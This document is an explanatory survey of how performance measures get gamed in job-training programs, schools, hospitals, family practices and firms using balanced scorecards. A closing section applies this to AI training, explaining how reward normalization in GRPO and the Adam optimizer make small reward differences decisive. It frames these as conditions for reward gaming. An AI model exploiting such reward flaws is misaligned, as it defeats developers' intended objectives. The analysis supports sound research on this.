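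The published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, examines the introduction of JTPA's 13-week measures and reports evidence consistent with distortion. The 2011 book cautiously calls the result "some evidence". The test can't detect inflation if every center inflates its figures by the same amount, because the correlation doesn't change. It also requires an estimate of true value and records of the measure from before it was tied to rewards, which few organizations have. Sloof and van Praag's *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* has since applied the test to company measures such as economic value added, a form of profit that deducts the cost of capital.

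### Did good short-term results mean larger gains?

A measure can be a poor guide to true value even if nobody games it. The randomized trial made it possible to check this for JTPA. In the late 1980s, 16 centers agreed to use a lottery to assign accepted applicants either to the program or to a control group that couldn't enter it for 18 months. The difference in later earnings between the two groups is an estimate of what the program added.

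A trial can measure the average gain for a group, but not the gain for any one person. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) therefore divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by race, age, education, work history and similar characteristics. They calculated each group's average short-term result and its gain from the program, then checked whether groups with better short-term results had larger gains.

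The table shows how much the gain in total earnings changed, on average, with each improvement in a short-term result.

| Better short-term result | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 more in hourly wage at departure | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| $10 more in weekly earnings after 13 weeks | −$37 | −$121 | +$67 | −$208 |
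| 10 points more employment at departure | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| 10 points more employment after 13 weeks | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

Heckman and colleagues made the same comparisons for gains in employment, bringing the total to 32 estimates, of which 20 are negative. None of the short-term measures explained more than about 12% of the differences in gains between groups, and most explained less than 5%. The measures taken 13 weeks after trainees left usually did no better than those taken on the day they left.

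The low percentages overstate how poorly the measures predicted gains, because the estimated gains contain a lot of random error that no measure could predict. The evidence that higher scores on the measures went with smaller gains is also weak. Only one of the 32 estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

There is better evidence that the short-term earnings measures failed to track the training's effect. If an extra $10 in weekly earnings were a lasting effect of the training, it would add up to $780 over 18 months, or $390 for someone who worked half the time. The estimated effects are −$37 for women and +$67 for men, with margins of error of roughly $180 and $150. Most of the differences in short-term earnings between groups must therefore have come from something other than the program.

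A perverse relationship is at least plausible, because good training can lead people to go back to school, which lowers their earnings now and raises them later. Research on other programs found similar results. Heckman and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies, of which four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. The most favorable study was of a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Its trainees were similar to one another and all received the same training, so differences in their results may have reflected differences in gains more closely than they did in JTPA.

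### Choosing applicants who will score well

Critics of JTPA worried most about cream-skimming, which means admitting the applicants who will produce good results instead of those who will gain most from the training. A center that admits a skilled welder between jobs can probably report soon afterward that he found a well-paid job, even if he learned nothing there.

Carolyn Heinrich's detailed study of a center in Illinois, in the 2011 book, found that staff favored applicants who were likely to meet the standards. But another study in the book found that eligibility rules, people's own choices and lack of information about the program also explained who took part.

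Cream-skimming reduces the total gain only if the people the center turns away would have gained more than the people it admits. To test this, Heckman and colleagues ranked the earnings of program participants and the control group separately, then compared the two groups at each percentile. For women, the difference in earnings over 18 months was zero up to the 20th percentile, where nobody in either group had any earnings. It was fairly constant at around $800 from there to the 90th percentile, and larger in the top tenth. For men, the difference varied more but showed no strong trend.

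By these estimates, a center that admitted a woman at the 80th percentile instead of one at the 30th would improve its results without changing the total gain. A center that served only the bottom fifth would achieve very little. The method assumes that training doesn't change how people rank, so a woman at the 30th percentile with training would also have been at the 30th without it.

Comparing groups avoids this assumption but also gives no clear answer. Women on welfare gained $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost $947, so a center that avoided welfare recipients would have done harm. Men who already had jobs gained $2,839 over 18 months, while men who were neither working nor looking for work lost $2,194, so favoring employed men would have helped. Most other differences between groups were too uncertain to interpret. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream-skimming had little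 effect on efficiency.

Cream-skimming may still have been unfair. The act told centers to serve people who could benefit from training and were "most in need" of it, and a center can neglect the neediest people without reducing total earnings. The trial also provides no evidence about the people staff turned away before the lottery. At one site, only about a third of applicants reached the lottery.

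### Does JTPA show that gaming stays bounded?

JTPA is weaker evidence than it seems that gaming does only limited damage. Centers chose applicants and dates to suit the measures, yet the program still raised many participants' earnings, and the cream-skimming did little harm. But it did little harm for the same reason that the measures were bad, which is that short-term results were almost unrelated to how much participants gained from the program. A center that picked people likely to score well was picking almost at random with respect to those gains. For the choice of whom to admit, the angle between the measures and true value was close to 90 degrees.

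If the relationship had been strongly negative, the same behavior would have kept out the people who stood to gain most. The centers would have shown no more restraint, and their reports would have looked just as good. The small loss therefore depended on a fact about trainees that nobody had established when the government chose the measures.

The rules also let centers delay a report by no more than 90 days, and the typical award was a modest part of the budget. We can't tell from the figures what centers would have done if their survival had depended on the employment rate. We also can't tell whether the incentives were worth having, because every center in the trial was subject to them. The standards may have made staff work harder for all their trainees, but Heckman and colleagues point out that their analysis could not detect this.

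### How officials changed the measures

In 1990, federal officials began measuring trainees' outcomes 13 weeks after departure instead of at departure. This made it harder for centers to pick a convenient departure date, because they couldn't know which trainees would have a job three months later. The officials also phased out the measure of cost per job, which they believed was discouraging longer training.

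Marschke studied both changes in a 2002 working paper that the 2011 book summarizes. The later measurement date appeared to encourage intensive training that raises long-term earnings. Dropping the cost measure offset this gain because it led centers to offer more vocational classes, which were the longest and most expensive kind of training but raised earnings least. This evidence suggests that the cost measure had steered centers toward better training, although it may also have tempted them to skimp on the classes they did offer.

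Centers could also game the 13-week measures. Courty and Marschke found signs that centers gave former trainees short-term help, such as transportation allowances, that would keep them in work until the follow-up date. The help may have been useful, but the same money could have paid for training with longer-lasting effects.

The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA in 2000, moved the follow-up to six months and had states take the results from unemployment insurance records. Under JTPA, most states had relied on telephone surveys by program staff. States negotiated their targets with the Department of Labor, and those that met them could receive between $750,000 and $3 million. Because states were expected to improve continuously, they had a reason to start with poor results that they could easily improve on. Cream-skimming also remained a concern. A 2002 report by the General Accounting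 Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the need to meet targets might be the main factor in deciding who received services.

The new program tried a measure closer to true value, the change in a trainee's earnings from before the program to after it. But people often enter training just after losing a job. Someone who loses a job paying $1,500 a month, enrolls and then finds similar work will show a gain of $1,500 a month even if the training was worthless. Economists call the temporary fall in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip. The department later dropped the measure and went back to counting what people earned six months after they found work, without subtracting their earlier earnings.

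## How much gaming did performance pay and targets cause in schools, hospitals and government offices?

JTPA rewarded organizations but seldom the people who worked in them. Schools and health services have tried more personal incentives, from bonuses for individual teachers to threats against hospital managers. The harm these incentives did depends on the kind of gaming as well as the amount. In the book by Heckman and colleagues, Courty and Marschke distinguish accounting manipulations, which change only the figures, from gaming that damages the organization's work. They also identify "marginal misallocations", where the extra effort does some good but would have done more elsewhere.

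### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), estimate how often school staff in Chicago falsified students' answers on a multiple-choice test, using every answer from students in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000. When a teacher changes answer sheets, her students' scores tend to jump one year and stall or fall the next, and many of their answer sheets match on a run of consecutive questions. These two patterns are almost unrelated in ordinary classes, so an excess of classes with both is a sign of cheating.

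Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff cheated on at least one of the four parts of the test in 4–5% of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher. When they altered six answers for half the students in a class as an experiment, their method caught fewer than 60% of the altered classes. Their estimate also leaves out teachers who filled in blank answers at random, which seems to have been common.

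In 2002 the school district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain since the previous year.

| Type of class | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Math, original test | Math, retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
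| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The typical gain across the district was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in math. The classes in the middle row had learned about half as much as a typical class, and cheating had hidden this. The district had introduced the incentive to expose bad teaching, but for those children it had the opposite effect.

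Cheating had a small effect on the district's average. On any one part of the test, the estimated share of cheating classes was at most about 2%. If all of them had inflated their reading scores by 16 points, as the most suspicious classes did, the district's average would have been about 0.3 points too high. Milder cheating that the method missed would add to this.

Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The district then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading. If a school didn't improve, the district could close it and dismiss its staff. It also required children in some grades to reach a minimum score before they could move up. Teachers could not earn a bonus under either policy, and the district did not dismiss the staff of any elementary school on probation during the study.

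Cheating still increased in low-scoring classes, where the policies mattered most. In classes whose past scores were one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given part of the test by roughly half a percentage point. The average rate was 1.1%, so the two policies together would have about doubled it. Cheating did not increase in classes with average or better students.

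Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, probably because the grades took different tests with different answers. Jacob and Levitt think safeguards like those used for college entrance exams could prevent much of this cheating cheaply, but they doubt any safeguard could stop every kind of gaming. For example, they cite evidence that schools served more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during testing.

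### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

A school can raise its scores without cheating and still teach its students little. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in rural Kenya that could detect this. A Dutch charity chose 50 of 100 schools at random and offered their teachers prizes in 1998 and 1999. The prizes were goods such as suits and tea sets, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. All the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in a school won or lost together, depending on their students' average score in the district exams or how much it improved. The charity also gave students in all 100 schools a separate exam that didn't count toward the prizes.

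| Outcome in the second year | Effect of the prizes |
| --- | --- |
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Share of students who took the district exams | +7 percentage points |
| Score on the district exams | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Score on the charity's exam | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Dropout rate | No significant change |
| Teacher attendance | No significant change |

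The formula gave absent students very low scores to stop schools from keeping weak students away from the exams. This also made it easier to win by getting more students to take them. In a school with 100 students, about 59 would normally take the exams and score 38 on average, while the others would count as about 13. Getting seven more students to take the exams would raise the school's average by about 1.8 points, while better scores among those who took them added only 1 point. Higher participation therefore accounted for almost two thirds of the gain on the formula.

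Teachers held more test preparation sessions, and their students got better at multiple-choice questions relative to questions requiring a written answer. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had also assigned more homework, but their students reported no more homework than students in other schools. The scheme didn't make anything measurably worse, so most of the extra effort seems to have been wasted rather than harmful. Glewwe and colleagues found one school where teachers had helped students cheat.

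The contrast between the two exams is less certain than the table suggests. The gain on the district exams is only weakly significant, and the difference between the two effects isn't significant. The result for the charity's exam is compatible with a gain of up to about 0.1 standard deviations. Still, a similar pattern appeared in Kentucky, where an incentive program raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations and had much smaller effects on another test.

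### Bonuses for Indian teachers

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found more encouraging results in the state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 100 rural primary schools to bonuses for individual teachers, 100 to bonuses shared by the whole school and 100 to no bonus. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point by which their students' average math and language scores improved, except that the first 5 points didn't count in the first year. A teacher whose class improved by 12 points that year would get 3,500 rupees, compared with a monthly salary of about 8,000.

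After two years, students in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in math and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which did not count toward their teachers' bonuses. Muralidharan and Sundararaman included questions that tested familiar material in an unfamiliar way, and the students improved on those as well. The bonuses did not lead more students to miss the tests. Other schools in the project received an extra teacher or a grant for materials. This help cost more than the bonuses, but students in those schools gained less than half as much.

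In the trial's theoretical model, a bonus can increase learning even when it distorts teaching. Suppose an hour of good teaching is worth 1 unit of learning and an hour of exam drill is worth 0.8, and that a bonus leads a teacher to do 15 hours of drill a week and nothing else. Learning rises from 10 to 12 if she previously did 10 hours of good teaching, but falls from 14 to 12 if she previously did 14. A distorting bonus is therefore more likely to increase learning where teachers do little without one, as in India, where a quarter of teachers were absent on a given day and fewer than half were teaching.

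### Why did the two trials differ?

Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because about 20% of the Kenyan teachers were absent too. The size of the rewards doesn't explain it either, since the Indian bonuses averaged about 3% of annual salary, or 36% of monthly salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes.

The two programs had different payment rules. In India, every additional point earned money, so teachers of weak and strong classes both had a reason to improve. In Kenya, a school had to outperform others to win anything, and a teacher could share the prize whether or not she had contributed. After two years in India, individual bonuses had produced gains of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for shared bonuses. But the gain from shared bonuses was about the same as the gain on Kenya's district exams, so the difference in payment rules doesn't explain why learning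 in Kenya didn't show up on the other exam.

The tests may explain more. India's were new and included unfamiliar questions, and teams from outside the school gave and graded them, so it was hard to prepare for them without teaching the subject. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suggest that exam practice in India may be close to good teaching. Glewwe and colleagues more cautiously point out that some of the Indian questions were multiple choice, so better test-taking skills could have helped in every subject.

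Glewwe and colleagues offer another explanation, which would count against weak incentives if true. A limited reward may be enough to get teachers to do easy things that raise the score, such as persuading students to take an exam, but it may take a strong reward to get them to teach better. A weak incentive could then produce gaming and little else. Neither trial tested this by varying the size of the reward. *Pay by Design*, which compares several bonus formulas for teachers, notes that there is little evidence on whether the more sophisticated designs work better than simpler ones in practice. Trials in New York and Tennessee found that performance pay had no effect on learning.

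### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the 2000s, the British government set waiting-time targets for English hospitals and threatened the managers of hospitals that missed them. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compare it to Soviet planning, which succeeded at first and then collapsed. The system was based on the assumptions that the measured part of health care could stand for the whole and that gaming wouldn't matter.

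*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, by the same two authors, argues that waiting times are one of the few measures in health care that officials can interpret directly. Death rates are harder to interpret and can raise false alarms, and there are no usable data for much of clinical quality. The government and the public therefore can't tell whether a hospital that reports meeting its targets is doing well, neglecting something unmeasured, defeating the purpose of the target or reporting false figures.

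The waiting-time target at Bristol Eye Hospital applied to new patients, and the hospital met it partly by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result. Family doctors had a target of offering every patient an appointment within two working days. According to *Performance targets*, a web page that cites Bevan and Hood, many practices met it in 2005 by refusing to book appointments more than two or three days ahead. This made it harder for patients to arrange a checkup two weeks in advance, although the target was meant to make seeing a doctor easier.

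Waiting times did fall "sharply and steadily", according to the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in a summary of Bevan's research. Other changes could have caused this, so Scotland, which didn't adopt England's harsh approach to targets, is a useful comparison. The United Kingdom's four health services were very similar except in how governments managed them, according to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*. In a 2010 article, Carol Propper and colleagues found that the targets reduced waits in England relative to Scotland. They found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left in worse health. In 2009, Steven Kelman and John Friedman similarly found that the target of treating emergency patients within four hours made waits much shorter, and they found no evidence of the side effects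 that critics had predicted.

These studies don't contradict the Bristol case. Twenty-five patients are far too few to change a national average, and figures on patients' health at discharge don't include someone who slowly loses her sight between outpatient appointments. The comparison with Scotland is good evidence that the targets didn't cause widespread harm of the kinds that hospitals recorded, but it can't rule out harm in the areas where, as Bevan and Hood complain, nobody had data.

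### The family doctors' contract

In 2004, the United Kingdom tied about a quarter of family doctors' income to their results on 146 indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with controlled blood pressure. This was a much stronger incentive than those in the teacher trials. It also gave practices an obvious way to game their scores, because they could exclude patients from an indicator if the patients refused treatment, ignored repeated invitations or were unsuitable for it. Suppose 70 of a practice's 100 diabetic patients meet a target. If the doctor excludes 10 of the other 30, the practice's score rises from 70% to about 78% without any change in anyone's health.

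Without the exclusion rule, doctors would have a reason to press unsuitable treatment on patients or to avoid taking them on. Tim Doran and colleagues found in 2008 that the typical practice excluded only about 5% of patients, which suggests that widespread abuse was unlikely, but one can't tell from that rate whether each exclusion was justified.

Stephen Campbell and colleagues found in 2009 that care for asthma and diabetes improved faster for a time after the contract began, although quality had already been rising. The improvement then slowed, and aspects of care for asthma and heart disease that earned no money got worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this decline when tasks compete for a doctor's time. Every practice in the country got the contract at once, so there was no comparison group to show how care would have changed without it.

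### Team bonuses in job centers

Simon Burgess and colleagues evaluated a pilot scheme at Jobcentre Plus, the British agency that pays unemployment benefits and helps people find work. Whole teams earned bonuses for meeting targets for the quantity and quality of their work. On average the scheme had no effect on output, but small teams produced more and large teams produced less. Quality barely changed in either.

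Burgess and colleagues attribute the difference to free riding. In a large team, one person's effort hardly affects the bonus, and colleagues can't easily see who is slacking. This explains why a bonus might do nothing in a large team, but not why output would fall, since staff could have carried on as before. The lack of harm to quality is only mildly reassuring, because the agency measured quality less precisely than quantity and might have missed a small decline.

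### Did weak incentives keep the gaming in check?

If weak incentives were the main protection, gaming should be worst where rewards were strongest. The cases don't line up that way.

| Case | Incentive | Who controlled the records | Gaming | True outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago schools | Threat of closure, no bonuses | School staff | Cheating in at least 4–5% of classes | Not separately measured |
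| Kenyan schools | Prizes worth 21–43% of a month's pay | Outside monitors | Coaching and higher exam participation | Flat |
| Indian schools | Bonuses averaging 36% of a month's pay | Outside testers | None found | Rose |
| English hospitals | Threats to managers | Hospitals | Serious local cases | Waits fell, no general harm found |
| Family doctors | About a quarter of income | Practices | Little sign of excessive exclusions | Mixed |
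| Job centers | Team bonuses | The agency | None evident | Flat on average |

Comparisons between countries and professions are rough, and the strength of a threat is hard to compare with that of a bonus. The best evidence that the strength of an incentive matters comes from within Chicago, where cheating rose only in the classes that the new policies put under pressure. But the difference in cheating between classes where it was easy and classes where it was hard was about as large as the effect of the policies. Outside testers are also the most obvious reason why Indian teachers with money at stake didn't cheat, while some Chicago teachers cheated with no money at stake.

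Professional norms are harder to assess because none of these studies measured them. In Chicago, even in low-scoring classes under both policies, the estimated rate of cheating on each part of the test was only 2% or 3%, although changing a few answers was easy and the district rarely checked for cheating. Most teachers may have thought cheating was wrong, or the reward may have been too small to tempt them. Norms are a less convincing explanation for India, where so many teachers didn't come to work.

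Gaming in these services wasted effort more often than it reversed the purpose of the incentive. Reversals did happen in particular places, such as Bristol's eye clinics and the Chicago classes where falsified scores hid bad teaching. In both cases, staff under pressure could improve the figures by neglecting or concealing something that nobody else was checking. A smaller reward would have made this less tempting, but counting follow-up appointments in Bristol or sending outside testers to Chicago would have addressed it more directly.

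## Does adding more performance measures curb gaming in organizations?

Organizations often try to stop gaming by adding a measure of what the first one missed. In Bristol, that would have meant counting follow-up appointments alongside the waiting-time target. Feltham and Xie's 1994 model shows when this should work. Experience with real scorecards is less encouraging, partly because somebody has to decide how much each measure counts.

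### Combining flawed measures

Suppose a job has three equally valuable tasks, so that v = (1, 1, 1), and that effort costs the agent half the sum of her squared efforts. The surplus is highest, at 1.5, when she does one unit of each task. If the firm can measure only the first task, the best rate it can pay for that task is 1. She then does one unit of it, worth 1, at a cost of 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5, a third of the maximum. Measuring a second task raises the share to two thirds, and measuring all three achieves the full surplus.

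The firm doesn't need a separate measure for each task. Suppose one measure responds to the tasks in the proportions (2, 1, 0) and another in the proportions (0, 1, 2). Either one alone yields at most 60% of the attainable surplus. If the firm pays 0.5 per unit of each measure, the agent earns 1 for every unit of every task, so the two distorted measures together give her exactly the right incentives.

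In general, a firm can reward any weighted sum of its measures, and it needs a sum that points in the same direction as v. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, gives Feltham and Xie's formula for the best weights when the agent doesn't mind risk. If the columns of a matrix P show how each measure responds to the tasks, the weights are

b = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀv.

The agent then chooses the efforts Pb, which are the closest to v that these measures can produce. Statisticians use the same formula to fit a regression line.

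With these weights, an extra measure never hurts, because the firm can always give it a weight of zero. It helps only if closing the gap between the ideal efforts and the efforts under the existing measures would change its value. When the firm pays for the first task alone, that gap is (0, 1, 1). A second measure of the first task does nothing to close it, and neither does a measure that rises with the second task and falls equally with the third.

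### Where the argument breaks down

Adding measures can reduce the surplus if the firm weights them wrongly. Suppose the firm has two measures of the first task and one of each of the other two tasks, and pays 1 per unit on every measure. The agent then earns 2 for each unit of the first task and does two units, and her effort costs as much as those units are worth to the firm. The total surplus is two thirds of what is attainable, the same as if the firm had never measured the first task. If the firm added a third measure of that task at the same rate, it would do better to pay a fixed wage.

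Each new measure also exposes a risk-averse agent to more noise. If the measure of the third task is noisy enough that rσ² equals 1, the best incentive rate for that measure is 0.5. At that rate it adds a sixth of the attainable surplus instead of a third, and at a rate of 1 it adds nothing.

Adding measures can curb manipulation when each measure needs a different trick to fake. If there is one valuable task with one measure, and the agent can raise that measure as easily by faking results as by working, the best pay rate is 0.5 and the firm gets half of the attainable surplus. If the firm instead has four measures of the same task, each needing a different trick, it can lower the rate on each to 0.2. Each trick is then less tempting, but real work raises all four measures and so earns a combined rate of 0.8. The firm's share of the attainable surplus rises to 80%. With n measures, the share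 is n/(n + 1).

If a single trick raises all four measures, the share stays at half no matter how many measures the firm adds. The effect of adding measures therefore depends on how many different things an agent would have to fake. The same question arises when developers combine several rewards in AI training.

Measuring also costs money. In the three-task example, the third measure adds 0.5 to the surplus, so the firm should leave that task unmeasured if collecting the measure would cost more than that. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, considers a firm that can buy better measures itself or hire a supervisor to gather them. The supervisor may be more efficient, but the firm can't see how hard she works, so she needs incentives too. Thiele finds that hiring her generally makes sense if the existing measures are distorted enough and the firm can evaluate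 her precisely.

### The balanced scorecard

The best-known scheme with many measures is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. It usually has 15 to 20 measures in four categories: finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. A company is supposed to derive the measures from its strategy, so that managers can see whether they have improved one area at the expense of another. Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, cite surveys in which 26% of firms in Germany, Switzerland and Austria and 44% in North America used it.

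Kaplan and Norton meant the scorecard mainly as a way to communicate strategy, and they were wary of using a formula to set pay from it. If a bonus depends on a weighted sum of the measures, a manager who excels on a few objectives can earn a large one while failing on the rest. They suggested paying no bonus unless she reaches a minimum on every critical measure, or letting her superiors judge the results.

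According to Budde, the formula is harmless if the scorecard is balanced, meaning that nobody can change one measure without changing either another measure or true value. If the scorecard is balanced and no measure merely repeats the others, some set of weights gives a risk-neutral manager the right incentives. But this definition excludes by assumption much of what counts as gaming. For example, the scorecard isn't balanced if a manager can raise customer ratings by pressing loyal customers to fill in the survey, without changing anything else.

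Customer surveys raise another difficulty, because a court might not be able to check them. A firm can then reward good survey results only at its discretion, and Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that a good formula can make promises of discretionary bonuses impossible to believe. Budde avoids this by keeping the formula and using the bonus only for what the formula misses. In his example, a formula that uses only the verifiable measure yields 0.9 of an attainable surplus of 1. A firm that replaced the formula with a discretionary bonus for the whole job would owe the manager 1 to protect a yearly gain of 0.1, and would keep its promise only at interest rates up to 10%. A firm that kept the formula would owe her a bonus of only 0.1, and would keep its promise at interest rates up to 100%. The example assumes that the firm can see exactly how the manager affected each measure.

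### Seventeen measures in place of one

Griffith and Neely studied what happened when part of a heating and plumbing distributor changed from one performance measure to many. The company's British branches, which averaged about 10 staff, used to earn bonuses based only on their profits. Senior managers worried that branch managers were timing investments to suit their bonuses, competing with neighboring branches for the same customers, and neglecting customer loyalty.

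In August 2002, one division replaced the profit bonus with a scorecard of 17 measures. Each month a branch earned 3 points for every measure graded green, 1.5 for amber and none for red. Each staff member received £1 per point, up to £51 a month, about 5% of a typical salary. Another division kept the profit bonus, and Griffith and Neely compared each scorecard branch with the nearest branch of that division, on average 4.5 kilometers away.

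Sales in the scorecard branches rose by about £4,500 a month relative to neighboring branches. But transport, labor and other costs rose at least as much, so trading profits did not increase and later fell by about £1,000 a month. The company suspended the scheme in July 2004.

The results varied a lot between branches. Those that earned an above-average share of the points for non-financial measures increased both sales and profits, while in the others costs rose, sales didn't and profits fell. The pattern also held among branches whose finances had been poor before the scorecard, which is some evidence against the explanation that good managers do well on everything. Branches with experienced managers gained more. Griffith and Neely's explanation is that a monthly report might show that a manager had lost 5% of her customers, but she had to work out for herself which ones had left and why.

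The economist Michael Jensen had predicted this kind of trouble. He objected that a scorecard doesn't specify how managers should trade one objective against another, so they may put their effort into whatever is easiest. The company's scheme gave every measure three points, regardless of its effect on profits. One branch manager told the researchers that he worked on the red and amber grades he could easily influence. "The ones I couldn't do, I just had to leave," he said. Others complained that the figures were wrong, or that they couldn't make customers without money pay their bills.

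The study is a good test of whether this scorecard raised profits, since the branches had similar customers and the total bonus budget hardly changed. It is a weaker test of the effect of adding measures, because the company also took away managers' discretion over who got the bonus and gave them much more information. Griffith and Neely did not count how often managers gamed either scheme, so the old abuses may have declined even though profits did not improve.

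Comparisons between companies are more favorable to broad measurement but harder to interpret. *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that firms using a broader set of measures than similar competitors had higher stock returns. Firms with a balanced scorecard process were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but their economic performance was almost the same as other firms'. Well-run firms may measure more things, so broader measurement may not have caused the higher returns.

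### What supervisors do with the weights

A firm that doesn't know how to weight its performance measures can leave the weighting to supervisors. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer followed such a scheme for several years at Global Financial Services, an international retail bank that had previously used a bonus formula. According to a summary of their findings by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some of the measures on the scorecard, considered factors that weren't on it and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave most weight to financial results. Non-financial measures that better predicted those results did not get more weight than worse predictors.

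Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard. Supervisors may have had good reasons for some of their choices, because discretion is useful when the formula has missed something. But an employee who can't tell which measures will count this time has little reason to work on any one of them. Ederer and colleagues' argument for secrecy doesn't justify the scheme, since it requires the employee to think that the neglected task might be the one that pays, and at this bank she could reasonably expect her pay to depend on the financial results.

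Even a conscientious supervisor may neglect some measures. Lipe and Salterio tested this in 2000 with an experiment in *The Balanced Scorecard*, which Taylor (2004) summarizes. They gave 58 business students the strategies, targets and results of two divisions of a clothing company and asked them to evaluate the divisions' managers. Some measures were common to both divisions, while others were unique to one. Students rated managers higher when their divisions did well on the common measures, but results on the unique measures made no detectable difference.

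The measures that divisions share are often financial, while those unique to one division tend to capture what is special about its strategy. If superiors ignore the unique measures, a division with a long scorecard has the same incentives as one with a short list of financial targets. Still, the students had some reason to rely on shared measures, which let an evaluator compare divisions and so help to separate good management from good luck.

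Later experiments suggest that evaluators can learn to use the other measures. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in an article also called *The Balanced Scorecard*, found the same bias toward common measures. But when they explained how particular measures were linked to the division's strategy, evaluators relied more on those measures than on the common ones. Gagne, Hollister and Tully, in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators used both common and unique measures even in the ordinary setting. All these experiments test how people judge a scorecard they are given, so they can't show how managers behave once they know which measures their superiors look at.

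### When have more measures helped?

According to Columbia Business School, the economist Ann Bartel, who reviewed the subject for employers in *Multitasking at work* (2017), recommends evaluating several dimensions of performance "where appropriate". The evidence suggests that employers use scorecards of this kind more often than is appropriate.

Additional measures seem most likely to reduce gaming when they capture what people would otherwise sacrifice, as Safelite's penalty for faulty work did. Using several measures of the same goal may also help people remember the goal itself. *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which managers tended to treat a measure as if it were the strategy, but did so less when their pay depended on several measures of the same objective.

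When important work remains unmeasured, or tasks compete for the same hours, adding measures tends to shift neglect from one task to another. The University of Rochester's business school changed its evaluations and rewards in the early 1990s to encourage better teaching. According to Thiele, teaching improved significantly and research output declined. That isn't necessarily a loss, since the school may have wanted this trade. The result for British family doctors is harder to defend. They were paid on a long list of indicators, but some care left off the list got worse. Job-training officials repeatedly replaced or redefined measures that seemed to do harm, and had to keep looking for new problems.

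Paying a lot for a badly measured objective increases gaming, as in the model by Chaigneau and Sahuguet. Paying very little for it avoids most of the gaming but may achieve nothing. Meridian's *The Dilution of Incentive Compensation* (2023), an opinion piece by a pay consultancy, criticizes companies for adding imprecise measures with low weights to executives' bonuses and reducing the weight on financial and operational results to make room. An executive has little reason to pursue an objective worth 5% of her bonus, but the company can still report that her pay depends on it. Outsiders then find it harder to tell which results she is working for.

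## Is training on a reward signal by its nature the strongest possible incentive?

An employer can make a measure matter less by paying less for it, but if a developer cuts a model's reward to a twentieth, training may go on exactly as before. This is the main reason to think a reward signal is always a high-powered incentive. However, developers stop training long before the model reaches the behavior that would receive the most reward, which is the main reason to doubt that claim.

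### Why paying less may change nothing

If nothing in training counts against the reward, the best policy is the one with the highest average reward. Dividing every reward by ten also divides each policy's average by ten, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A worker does less on a lower piece rate because effort is a burden. A model has no wage to spend, no leisure to give up and no other employer to go to, so even a tiny difference in reward is enough to decide between two outputs. It is like a home contractor who drops careful work for a one-cent bonus because rushing is no more tiring.

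Some training methods also remove the scale of the rewards at every step. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on mathematics and code, the model answers the same prompt several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training makes the last answer more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.58. If the last answer had scored 0.01, the weights would have been the same, apart from a tiny difference due to a constant that prevents division by zero. A grader's slight preference for one answer can therefore affect training as much as the difference between success and failure.

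A developer can leave out the division by the standard deviation, but many also use an optimizer called Adam, which has much the same effect because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. The developer can still change the balance between one reward and another, or between the reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

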